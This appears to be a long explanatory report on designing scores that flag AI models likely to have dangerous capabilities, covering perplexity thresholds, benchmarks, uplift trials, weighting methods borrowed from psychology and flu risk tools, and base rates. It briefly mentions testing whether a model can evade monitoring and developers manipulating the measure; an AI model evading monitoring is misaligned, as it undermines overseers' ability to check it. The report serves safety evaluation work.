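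Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% probability would have a log-perplexity of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have 0.69.

Pachocki's case for using perplexity as a safety metric starts from the fact that benchmarks saturate. On MMLU, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores cannot honestly go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. Perplexity kept falling after that, and OpenAI's figures show new abilities appearing as it fell. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and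 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better.

Perplexity has a practical advantage for a risk score because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It can also be compared across companies. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's report that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI.

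The evidence linking perplexity to danger comes from one company's models, and OpenAI matched abilities to perplexity levels after seeing both. As thezvi points out, nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so perplexity and dangerous capabilities could have changed together without one causing the other. A better test would be to run the finished version of Microsoft's model on the hacking evaluations used for Sol. If perplexity predicts cyber capability well, the two models should get similar scores.

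Pachocki admits four weaknesses: developers use different data, perplexity does not translate into performance on particular tasks, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and training a model to reason makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

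The most serious for prediction is that reinforcement learning can raise ability a great deal while the loss stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
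| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but it scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and would rather combine benchmarks of finished models with other checks, such as direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

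In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress therefore happened without any change in perplexity, although the uncertainty interval runs from 35% to 75%.

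Ivanov's formula is a fairly accurate fitted score with two predictors. But Ivanov measured the fit on the same 19 models used to set the formula's coefficients, so it would probably do worse on new ones. OpenAI's figures come from a snapshot of the company's own code, and critics suspected that recent models look better on code because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov's result answers that concern, since it was much the same with web text and other data.

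Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a limit on perplexity would do some good. But they also find it plausible that further training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, measuring perplexity could give no warning of the most dangerous step.

On the evidence so far, perplexity is worth including in a score for unfinished models, because few other predictors are available. For a finished model, tests of the model itself are better because they reflect what the developer did after pretraining.

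### Domain benchmarks

A domain benchmark tests skills close to the dangerous capability, such as exploiting software flaws or troubleshooting a virology experiment. It should be the best predictor because, as in the invented table, it can pick up ability that general tests miss. OpenAI's Astra is consistent with this, since it far outperformed Sol on hacking tests before the company designated it Critical.

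The agreement is partly circular, though, because OpenAI's advisory group looked at those same tests when it made its decision. A fair check would cover many models and compare domain benchmarks with the parts of a full evaluation that do not include them, such as the supervised attack on a browser.

The link is less clear in biology. Astra exceeded most of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, but OpenAI did not consider High capability established. This caution makes sense because, in the trials CSIS describes, AI helped people write a laboratory procedure but did not significantly help them complete the work. A written benchmark measures something closer to writing a procedure than to carrying it out.

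Domain benchmarks become less informative over time, as MMLU did. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench was partly due to memorization, and even without memorization, a 100% would not distinguish Astra from a model twice as good. Developers of a score that relies on a domain benchmark therefore need to replace the benchmark with a harder one periodically and work out how results on the two tests compare. Item response theory can help if enough models take both.

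### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Uplift is the gain that AI gives to people attempting a harmful task. Measuring it takes trials with human participants, which can last months, while new models appear much more often. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a shortcut. They define uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and suggest estimating it from benchmark scores:

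U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers would fit to past trials. A developer could then put a new model's benchmark scores into the formula and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. Vaccaro and colleagues expect each danger to need its own benchmarks, such as graduate-level biology exams for weapons and coding and exploit-writing tests for hacking.

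They did not fit the formula, and the trials they list could not support it. Their table of published studies has nine entries, four of which give no uplift figure. The other five contain nine ratios in all, from trials with different tasks and scoring. Two of these studies tested three Claude models each:

| Model | Uplift in planning how to acquire bioweapons | Uplift in reconstructing a virus |
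|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 1.97 |

Within each study, the newer and stronger models gave more uplift, as they must for the proposal to work. But a formula with two benchmarks and a constant would fit any three models perfectly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. Pooling the studies would not solve this, because differences between trials can be as large as the differences between models that the formula is supposed to predict. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports an uplift of 2.1 in an earlier trial on acquisition planning, higher than the 1.7 for Sonnet 4 in the later trial.

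Measuring uplift as a ratio also causes problems. When people without AI fail completely, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that a new capability has appeared. An ordinary regression can't use infinite values, so the most alarming trials would drop out of the data. If people without AI already score 50%, the uplift can't exceed 2, however good the model is. Predicting the score of people with AI, then comparing it with the unaided score, would avoid both problems.

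### Release date

A model's release date works as a stand-in for the compute and better methods that developers accumulate over time, and unlike compute, it is always public. Pimpale and colleagues tested how well release date works as a predictor, using 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

They sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted their formulas to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted them to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They compared training compute, release date, the common component of benchmark scores, and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the better one.

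For all models together, the typical error (the root mean square, which penalises large misses) was 6.8 percentage points for the common component and 8.0 for Elo. Compute was worse at 10.2, and release date was the worst at 14.6. Pimpale and colleagues then tried to forecast only the best models at each point, either directly or through one of the two ability measures. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

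| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst predictor of how capable individual models are, because developers release strong and weak models at around the same time, but it was the best starting point for roughly predicting how good the strongest model will be. It can help a government forecast when some model will reach a capability threshold, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular model has. The back-test also included few frontier models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months.

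Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents for January 2026. They used Elo as the intermediate step because nearly every leading model has a rating. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they predicted 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for the best available setups. On Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches human experts, they predicted 0.73.

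The researchers expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench in about December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A developer could hardly schedule safeguards around a range that wide. They also warned that the forecasts might be too low, because the data came almost entirely from models built before the rise of reasoning models.

Later evidence supports the warning about the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. If that is the rate after the change, the earlier rate was nearly 9 points a year, and a forecast that continued it would have been about 16 points too low after two years. That error is larger than any the choice between Elo and the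 common component could cause, and back-tests on the earlier years would not have revealed it.

The speed-up also makes it harder to separate the effect of the date from that of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI, however, finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. When two quantities rise steadily together for years, the data cannot show which of them predicts capability and which only rose at the same time. If growth in compute slows, as Whitfill and colleagues think it might before 2030, forecasts based on the date will diverge from forecasts based on compute.

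## Choosing the weights

A score's weights set how much each predictor counts. With hundreds of known outcomes, a statistician can fit the weights by choosing the values that best reproduce those outcomes. But someone scoring AI models may have only a few fully evaluated models, hardly any of which have the dangerous capability. Psychologists studied much the same problem in the 1970s and found that crude weights work surprisingly well, under conditions that AI scores only partly meet.

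### Weights without outcomes

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls such a model "proper" if its weights are the best possible for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they come from elsewhere, such as intuition or chance.

In two of the five studies that Dawes compared, judges saw ten facts about each of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois, including test scores, college grades and ratings by fellow students, and predicted the students' first-year grades. Dawes and a colleague then built 10,000 linear models with weights of random size, choosing the sign of each weight to match the direction they expected. They also tried unit weights, which are equal weights applied to predictors on a common scale. The last column below shows results for weights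 fitted by regression and tested on cases not used in the fitting. Each figure is the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
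| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Unit weights beat the average judge every time and did worse than fitted weights only in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients for each of its 11 predictors. The Illinois data had nine students per predictor. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it beats unit weights, though the figure depends on how the predictors relate to the outcome and to each other. The faculty ratings data had about 18 students per predictor, and regression still did clearly worse than unit weights.

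Dawes argues that the judges did poorly because people are good at choosing and coding predictors but bad at combining them. In one study, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. For an AI score, this suggests letting specialists decide which facts about a model matter and using a fixed rule to combine them.

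A linear model of a judge's own predictions also did better than the judge (0.50 against 0.33 in the Illinois study) because it applies the judge's policy consistently. A developer could build such a model from an advisory group's past decisions without knowing any outcomes. But unit weights did better than these models in all five studies, so the extra work may not be worthwhile.

Dawes also applies unit weights to outcomes that nobody can measure. A graduate school would like to admit students who will flourish professionally, but it has no precise definition of flourishing and would have to wait at least 20 years to see it. The school can still be fairly sure that past achievement counts in an applicant's favour, which is all that unit weights require. Harm from AI is similar, since people can often say which facts make a model more worrying long before anyone is harmed.

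Denver chose a police bullet this way in the 1970s. Ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. Policymakers could not agree on how much each of these mattered, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were outdone by another bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

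### Why unit weights come close to the best ones

Dawes attributes these results to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different predictor. If X and Y correlate at 0.7, the sums correlate at 0.96.

Unit weights require the predictors to be on a common scale, usually by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a benchmark score between 0 and 100 would outweigh the logarithm of training compute, which varies by only a few units among recent models. Each predictor must also be related to capability in the same direction whatever the values of the others, which Dawes calls conditional monotonicity. For example, a higher score on a hacking benchmark should indicate more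 cyber capability in both small and large models. The relationship need not be a straight line.

Under these conditions, a formula gives the validity of the sum, meaning its correlation with the outcome. Suppose there are M standardised predictors with validities r₁ to r_M. The covariance of their sum with the outcome is the sum of the validities. The variance of the sum is M, one for each predictor, plus the correlations between all the pairs, which come to M(M − 1) times their average, r̄. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

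r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Suppose three predictors each have a validity of 0.4. If they correlate at 0.5, their sum has a validity of 1.2 / √6, or 0.49. If they correlate at 0.9, its validity is 1.2 / √8.4, or 0.41, hardly better than one predictor alone.

| Predictors, each with validity 0.4 | Correlating at 0.5 | Correlating at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
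| 10 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.57 | 0.42 |

*Invented data.*

General AI benchmarks are closer to the right-hand column, so adding a different kind of predictor, such as whether the developer trained the model on biological data, helps more than adding another benchmark.

The formula also shows that adding a weak predictor can lower the validity of the sum. Two predictors with validities of 0.5 that correlate at 0.5 give a sum with a validity of 0.58. Adding a third with a validity of 0.1 that correlates at 0.5 with each of the others lowers this to 0.45. Fitted weights would give the third predictor little or no positive weight, but unit weights count it as much as the other two.

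### Turning an expert ranking into weights

Experts often know that one predictor matters more than another without being able to say by how much. Rank-order centroid weights need only the ranking. With n predictors, the one ranked k-th gets the weight

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

The name comes from geometry. With two predictors, the ranking implies that the first weight is between 0.5 and 1, and the formula uses the middle of that range, 0.75. With more predictors, it uses the centre of all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking.

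*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three formulas for turning ranks into weights and found centroid weights the most accurate for picking the best option. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* later compared rank-based weights with a large sample of weights that people had given directly. Centroid weights matched these relatively poorly, while a simpler method, in which each weight is 0.716 times the one before, was among the closest.

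| Rank | Unit weights | Fixed ratio of 0.716 | Centroid weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.040 |

Centroid weights are the steepest of the three and give the top predictor nearly half the total. Neither comparison tested whether the weights predict outcomes. When experts rank the predictors confidently but have never seen an outcome, the fixed ratio seems safer because it does less harm if their top-ranked predictor turns out to be poor.

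### Two scores for pandemic flu

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses centroid weights in its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), which scores animal flu viruses for pandemic potential. The tool is a good parallel to a danger score for AI models because pandemics are rare and severe, and experts have to judge a virus before it has caused one.

The tool described in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) covers ten "elements", such as human infections, transmission in laboratory animals and population immunity. It is used to assess how likely a virus is to start spreading among people, and how much damage it would do if it did. A panel of 29 experts ranked the elements separately for each question. For the first question, 27 of them ranked human infections as most important, so that element got the top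 weight of 0.2929. Specialists score a virus from 1 to 10 on the elements in their own field, and the tool multiplies each element's average score by its weight and adds the results.

Trock and colleagues give the lowest weight as 0.001, but the formula gives 0.01, and the ten weights add up to 1 only with 0.01. This error has almost no effect on the totals, but the choice of weights can matter a great deal, as their scores for three viruses show. The last column below recalculates the totals with equal weights, which make each virus's total the same for both questions.

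| Virus | Spread, IRAT weights | Damage, IRAT weights | Either question, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | 5.18 | 6.60 | 5.64 |
| H3N2 variant from pigs | 6.55 | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| H1N1 from a duck | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.33 |

Equal weights hardly change the totals for spread, but for damage they put the pig virus first, while the experts' weights put H5N1 first. The choice of weights matters for damage because the elements point in opposite directions. H5N1 causes severe disease but spreads poorly between laboratory animals, while the pig virus spreads well between them but causes milder disease. Dawes's finding holds when predictors do not correlate negatively. Benchmarks of related skills rarely correlate negatively, so weights should matter less in a score that predicts the result of a full evaluation. They matter more in a score that predicts harm in the world, because a capable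 model may have few users and a popular one may have little dangerous ability.

In spring 2013 a new virus, H7N9, infected people in China, and the CDC had to score it before the animal transmission studies were finished. Transmission in animals has the second-highest weight in the score for spread. *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018) describes how the assessors tried transmission scores of 1, 7 and 10, which gave totals of 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. They thought 7 most likely, because the virus could bind to human-type receptors and had already infected people. When the first results came in a month later, the experts' average score for transmission was 7, which gave a total of 6.4.

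Estimating the missing value from related evidence worked well here, and showing decision-makers the whole range made the gap clear. AI scores have similar gaps because few models have taken every test. A rule that gives a point for each "yes" treats a missing test as a "no", which is equivalent to scoring H7N9 at 1.

In 2014 the CDC compared ten groups of H5N1 viruses. Five elements would have had almost the same score for every group, so the assessors dropped them and divided their weight among the other five. The weights in an AI score also have to depend on which models are being compared. Knowing that a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations helps predict whether a randomly chosen model is dangerous, but it doesn't help identify the most dangerous of ten frontier models that are all above that line. The US government added the virus group that ranked third in the CDC's comparison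 to its vaccine stockpile, because production deadlines and contracts also affected the choice.

Burke and Trock call it a "common misconception" that IRAT predicts the next pandemic virus, and say that nobody understands how pandemics emerge well enough to predict it. Trock and colleagues warn that the numbers may create a false sense of precision. These disclaimers are reasonable, but they leave no agreed way to test whether the tool's weights are good.

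The World Health Organization's version, the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA), also uses centroid weights. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 assessments, with seven elements for the likelihood of spread and five for impact. The five impact weights are those in the centroid column above. H7N9 scored highest for likelihood, at 7.03 in 2016, but human cases fell sharply after China began vaccinating poultry in 2017.

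One assessment was a retrospective test. In 2017, experts scored the pig virus that supplied six of the eight gene segments of the 2009 pandemic strain, using only information available before that pandemic. Its likelihood score ranged from 5.46 to 6.03 because the experts were unsure about population immunity. It ranked sixth or seventh of the 11 for likelihood and tenth for impact. Yamaji and colleagues call the exercise a proof of principle and stress that TIPRA is not a tool for predicting which virus will cause the next pandemic. The exercise provides weak support for TIPRA because the only known positive case ranked in the middle for likelihood, even though the experts knew what the virus had led to.

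### Fitting weights to a few positive cases

When some outcomes are known, the usual way to fit weights to a yes-or-no result is logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a case is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

where each x is a predictor, each b is its weight, and a is the intercept, which sets the overall level. Raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b.

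Weights fitted to few positive cases can be very imprecise. In the earlier example, four of the twenty invented models had crossed the threshold, one of them with only a single point. Fitting an intercept and one weight for the total score gives probabilities of 1%, 9%, 42% and 85% for models with zero, one, two and three points. Each extra point multiplies the odds of having crossed the threshold by about 8, but the 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from about 1 to 55.

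Suppose specialists had instead judged the one positive model with a single point to be negative. Every model with fewer than two points would then be negative, and every model with more than two would be positive. A steeper curve would always fit better, so the best-fitting weight would be infinite. One borderline verdict, like OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology, can therefore determine whether the data yield a usable weight.

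Dawes's ratio of 15 or 20 is based on all the cases, but for a yes-or-no outcome the number of cases with the rarer result matters most. Allison (2012) explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is a small number of positive cases, not rarity itself. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 cases has too few positives (20), while a sample of 10,000 may have enough (200).

Medical statisticians have debated how many positives, or "events", each predictor needs. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known rule, ten events per predictor, to a 1996 study. Later studies recommended 10 to 20 to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the sample for real ones) and 20 to estimate accurately how well the model separates positives from negatives. Other researchers found that five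 are enough if the predictors are weakly correlated and the regression is penalised. Under the rule of ten, an AI score with three predictors would need 30 models that have the dangerous capability. If 2% of models had it, specialists would have to evaluate about 1,500 models to find that many.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues consider all these rules too simple, because the rules ignore how strong the predictors are and how much they overlap. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) supports this view. Across 227 prediction problems, an adequate sample often had between 5 and 50 events per predictor, but the number varied too much for any single rule to fit. Some problems seemed to need fewer than five, but these had few events overall, and in many of them accuracy was still improving as the sample grew.

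A newer approach sets a limit on overfitting and works out the sample size from that. Overfitted weights are too large, so statisticians multiply them all by a shrinkage factor below 1 to compensate. *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (2022) describes the usual target, a factor of at least 0.9, meaning that the weights are no more than about 10% too large. A common estimate of the factor is

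S = 1 − (number of predictors) / (likelihood ratio statistic)

where the likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the model fits than simply giving every case the base rate. With 4 positives among 20 models, the statistic cannot exceed 20, even for a model that separates the two groups perfectly. With three predictors, S is therefore at most 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. However good the predictors are, twenty models like these are too few to reach the target.

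A sample size that gives adequate performance on average may not be enough either. Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish it from the larger size needed to give adequate performance with high probability, say 80%. The larger size suits AI better, because a developer has only one set of evaluated models, and that set may be an unlucky one.

Penalised regression shrinks the weights as it fits them. It subtracts a penalty from the measure of fit that grows with the size of the weights, so a weight becomes large only if that fits the data much better. Firth's method, a related correction, gives finite weights even when the ordinary ones are infinite. But the strength of a penalty usually has to be chosen using the same small sample. A study cited by *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) found that penalised methods produced unreliable clinical models,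 especially when samples were small.

Another option is exact logistic regression, which avoids approximations that need large samples. According to the teaching notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, it works only with fewer than about 200 cases and does best with a few yes-or-no predictors. A collection of evaluated AI models could easily meet those conditions. Exact methods describe the uncertainty correctly but do not reduce it.

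### When regression is worth the trouble

Dawes later argued more strongly against regression. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and artificial datasets, derived weights from each sample by several methods, and tested the weights on the full dataset. They concluded that regression weights should almost never be used for prediction in social science unless there are more than 100 cases per predictor or the errors are extremely small.

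*Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018) partly repeats the simulations with values that Nelson considers more plausible for social science and gets quite different results. It recommends keeping ordinary regression unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the predictors relate to each other and to the outcome. The disagreement is mostly about what typical data look like. Nobody knows this for dangerous AI capabilities, so neither set of simulations settles the matter for AI. But unit weights have a large advantage when there are only a few positive cases, because they don't have to be estimated from the data.

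*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a post on the blog Minimally Sufficient, explains this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Unit weights are biased, since the true weights are seldom equal, but they don't vary from sample to sample. The post criticizes them for ignoring the data altogether, and suggests that researchers use all their data to test a rule when data are scarce, and begin to fit one only as data accumulate. This is good advice for AI, because ten evaluated models are too few to estimate three separate weights reliably but may be enough to show that a hand-weighted score is badly wrong.

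Simple rules can also stay accurate longer. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear rule with a flexible one that also learns curves and interactions. The paper proves, for a simplified case, that the linear rule predicts better in a new setting if the curved part learned in the old setting carries over at less than half its strength. A flexible rule fitted to AI systems from 2024 might learn a threshold or an interaction that no longer held once reasoning models appeared.

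Lin and colleagues also warn that linear rules fail when the linear relationship changes. For example, a weight for training compute that was right in 2023, whether fitted or chosen by hand, would underrate new models in 2026.

### Correcting for a sample rich in positives

Specialists tend to evaluate the most worrying models, so positive cases are probably more common among evaluated models than among all models. Political scientists have a similar problem with wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, and the countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. They show that researchers lose little information by keeping all the wars and a random sample of the peaceful pairs, usually no more than two to five times as many. This can cut data collection costs by up to 99%.

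Such a sample gives the right weights but too high an intercept, because wars are far more common in it than in the world. King and Zeng correct this by subtracting

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept, where τ is the share of positives in the whole population and ȳ is the share in the sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the evaluated AI models are positive but only 2% of all models are. The expression inside the logarithm is (0.98/0.02) × (0.3/0.7), or 21, so the correction divides the odds by 21. A fitted probability of 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, becomes 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. A fitted 90% becomes 30%.

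The result depends heavily on τ, the share of all models that are positive. If τ were 1%, the fitted probability of 50% would become 2.3%, and if τ were 5%, it would become 10.9%. The equivalent share is easy to find for wars, because historians can list them all, but for AI models it is a guess.

The correction also assumes that the sample contains either all of the positives or a random draw from them, and likewise for the negatives. King and Zeng give an example that violates this assumption, in which liver cancer patients at a hospital are compared with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients differ from the rest of the population both in having cancer and in having sought medical care, and the regression cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

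Selection of AI models breaks the assumption in a different way. If developers choose models for full evaluation because of high benchmark scores, and the regression includes those benchmarks, the fitted probabilities are already right for models with such scores. Selecting on the predictors does not bias logistic regression, so no correction is needed. Applying one would turn a correct 50% into a false 4.5%, a dangerous error in a safety score. If the choice also depended on something outside the score, such as an engineer's suspicion, neither figure would be right. The builder of a score therefore has to find out why specialists evaluated those models before correcting anything.

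King and Zeng describe a second problem: logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even in a random sample. A sample with many negatives and few positives gives a good idea of how high negatives can score, but it probably lacks the lowest-scoring positives. The fitted boundary therefore ends up too far towards the positives. For a case with one predictor whose weight is known, they approximate the error in the intercept as (π̄ − 0.5) / (nπ̄(1 − π̄)), where n is the number of cases and π̄ is the average probability. With 4 positives among 200 models, this comes to −0.12, making the odds about 11% too low. The error is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the weights.

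### Where equal weights fail

Unit weights do badly when one factor is decisive on its own. In an invented example, one predictor has a validity of 0.8, four others have validities of 0.2, and all five correlate at 0.2. Their sum has a validity of 1.6 / √9, or 0.53, so the builder would do better using the strongest predictor alone. In a real example reported by Dawes, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios they had asked to see, and were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, compared with roughly 78% for linear models that earlier researchers had fitted for the same kind of task.

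A single factor may be decisive when scoring AI models. A model that can break into a fully hardened browser without help is dangerous even if it writes poor chemistry answers and used little compute. A ten-item checklist with unit weights would give this ability one point, the same as a large user base. If the checklist's builder knows of such a factor, they can make it trigger a full evaluation regardless of the total score.

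A plain sum can misrank models when factors matter only in combination. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features together in pairs, and a plain sum still correlated with that value at 0.97. But a good average fit across all cases can hide errors among the few that matter. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it both knows how to make a pathogen and can guide a novice through the laboratory work. A checklist with two further items would give three points to a harmless model with the knowledge and both extras, but only two to a dangerous model with just the two essentials. Multiplying the essential factors avoids this error.

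Unit weighting also leaves a wrong sign uncorrected. With the three predictors of validity 0.4 that correlate at 0.5 with each other, counting one in the wrong direction cuts the validity of the sum from 0.49 to 0.28. Regression would give the right sign with enough data.

The sign of a predictor's weight is sometimes hard to guess. Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, so frequent refusals could mean that a model is safe to release, or that its developer knows it is capable and has taken precautions. OpenAI took the second view when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. A predictor whose sign is debatable is better left out, or replaced by a test on a version of the model that rarely refuses.

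### Ranking without probabilities

A hand-weighted score ranks cases but does not give the probability that any of them is positive. An IRAT score of 6 does not mean that a virus has a 60% chance of causing a pandemic, or that it is twice as risky as a virus with a score of 3. The CDC's experts defined the ranges for low, moderate and high risk rather than deriving them from observed frequencies.

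Critics of Dawes's work also objected that correlation is the wrong measure because it ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places, for example, only needs a good ranking to find the best applicants. This defence covers one use of an AI score, which is choosing models to evaluate. If specialists have time to evaluate five models this month, the score only has to put the right five at the top.

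It doesn't cover deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on how capable the model is, not how it ranks against others. A model can rank first on a list of harmless models or last on a list of dangerous ones.

Turning the total into a probability requires models with known outcomes, but fewer than fitting every weight would. The builder can keep the unit weights and fit only two numbers, an intercept and one weight for the total, however many predictors there are. In the example with twenty models, even those two estimates were very uncertain with four positive cases. With no positive cases, the builder can't estimate the probabilities from the data and has to ask experts for them.

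## Base rates and the meaning of a high score

Once the builder of a score has picked a cut-off, every model above it is flagged. How worried to be about a flagged model depends on how well the score separates models that have the dangerous capability from those that don't, and just as much on how common the capability is. The same flag can therefore mean that a model is probably dangerous in one group of models and probably harmless in another.

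### From a flag to a probability

In a hypothetical example, a regulator scores 400 models, of which 8 (2%) would turn out positive in a full evaluation. The score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so on average it flags 6.4 of the 8 positive models and 39.2 of the 392 negative ones. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are positive, is therefore 6.4 / 45.6, or 14%.

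The 80% is the share of dangerous models that get flagged. A regulator looking at a flagged model needs the share of flagged models that are dangerous, which is much lower here because there are 49 negative models for every positive one. Even a small error rate among the negatives can produce more false flags than true ones.

If 20% of the 400 models were positive, the same score would flag 64 of the 80 positives and 32 of the 320 negatives. Then 64 of the 96 flagged models, or 67%, would be positive.

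Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

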